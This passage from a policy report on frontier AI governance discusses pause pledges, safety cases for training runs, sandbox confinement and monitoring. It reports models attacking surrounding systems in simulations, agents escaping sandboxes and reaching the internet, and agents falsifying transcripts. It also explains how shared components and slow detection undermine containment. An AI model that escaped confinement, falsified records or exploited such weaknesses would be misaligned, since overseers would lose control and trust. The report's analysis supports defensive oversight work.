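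- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI can develop and release a model at the Critical level, but only with stronger safeguards during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the framework required the slowdown until those safeguards were ready. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level and released it two days later with stronger protections.

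Part of the evidence for releasing Astra came from a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than Astra on alignment, which shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that earlier company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in that situation from the February 2026 version of its policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

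The argument for such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it and build the same dangerous model a few months later with fewer precautions. But if three companies are level, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under a policy like this one. The duty to stop is therefore weakest when competition is closest, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to skip precautions.

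Anthropic nevertheless paused part of its work in July, five months after dropping the pledge. This shows that a company can stop without a written duty to do so. Without one, however, outsiders had no rule for judging whether Anthropic had stopped enough of its work or restarted too soon.

Much of the danger arose before any release, a stage that the documents companies write for regulators cover only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with EU and Californian law, applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get round oversight. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was for internal research only, might count as one of those internal models. But the Commission could use its power over models more easily if companies always had to cover internal testing.

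### A safety case before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have traditionally used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

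OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases for training on 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each increase in AI capability adds complexity.

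This is a default block in principle, since a run would have to stop unless the developer could document its safety. Safety is also harder to document for a training run than for a finished product, because the model keeps changing and nobody can test the version that next month's training will produce. The argument for continuing therefore has to depend more on the barriers around the model than on its good behaviour. In its November account, OpenAI accepts this and says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then.

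#### What it would have to show about confinement

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. A convincing safety case would have to show that all three attempts fail in the environment where the training will run, even when made by a model at least as capable as the one being trained.

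As with the battery fire tests, the number of attempts matters. A developer would need about 30,000 tests without an escape to support a claim that fewer than one run in 10,000 leads to one. At one escape per 10,000 runs, 30,000 real runs would still produce three escapes on average, and the July tests launched agents on roughly that scale. The case would therefore also have to show that one escaped agent cannot enable others to escape, so that the spread number between agents stays close to zero.

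Multiple barriers help only if no single flaw can defeat them all. Three independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred attempts will all fail together once in a million. If they share a component that disables all three once in a thousand attempts, the combined risk is about one in a thousand. In the July tests, the package service connected the agents to each other and to the internet, so their separate containers gave much less protection than the same number of independent barriers would have.

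Detection also has to be fast. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face attack, in which days passed between the first messages and the break-in, but perhaps not for Mythos 5's malicious package, which reached 15 systems in about an hour. Anthropic's new classifier instead blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is more like an interlock, but it also stops some harmless work.

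A safety case that relies on monitoring also has to show that the records are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. If a second record were kept where the agents could not access it, investigators could compare the two.

OpenAI's own tests show why such a case could not stay valid for long. The findings in its October post include ways of escaping hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI runs these tests to find such weaknesses itself, but each one is also a reason to doubt the previous assurance. A developer should repeat the relevant tests when it has a new model or changes a shared service.

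The proposal's main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Each stage now requires a safety review. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation may oversee it. Neither is as independent as a laboratory that tests a battery for its maker by burning it and publishes the method. METR's six days on site show that outsiders can examine sensitive material, but that visit came after the attack, and outsiders need to judge a safety case before the run.

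### Whether the whole industry should slow down

Some companies have paused on their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down together. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

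Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had already signed a letter asking for more coordination. The company says the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to pace development as soon as possible. Verification is the hard part, because a company that stops training needs some assurance that its rivals have stopped too, and it can see what they release but not what they train internally.

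ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted work in the summer of 2026 without a common agreement, which gives his view some support. But most of their halts followed an incident, and each was short or partial. Nobody yet knows whether a company would stop its main training for six months while its competitors carried on.

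The American government also opposes a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that President Trump would not hold the industry back. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The government had also relied on voluntary action in August. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra.

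OpenAI's account of the July attack contains a better argument against a broad halt than either of these. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If only the most cautious developers stopped, attackers would still get stronger tools, while defenders would wait longer for models that can find and repair flaws. This is a serious objection to halting all work on advanced models at a few companies, but a much weaker one to pausing a training run whose sandbox has failed. Defenders gain little from that run in the meantime, and OpenAI could move its safety work to secure environments before the pause.

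Other options fall between a single company's pause and an agreement that binds everyone. The thezvi post suggests that Anthropic, which had the strongest model after OpenAI shelved its own, should hold back its larger models until the end of the year unless a rival catches up. Such a promise puts the leader at relatively little disadvantage and lapses if others don't reciprocate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to the same post. Shared rules on containment would be easier to check than a limit on progress, because an outside tester can try to break out of a sandbox but cannot easily measure how fast a company is progressing.
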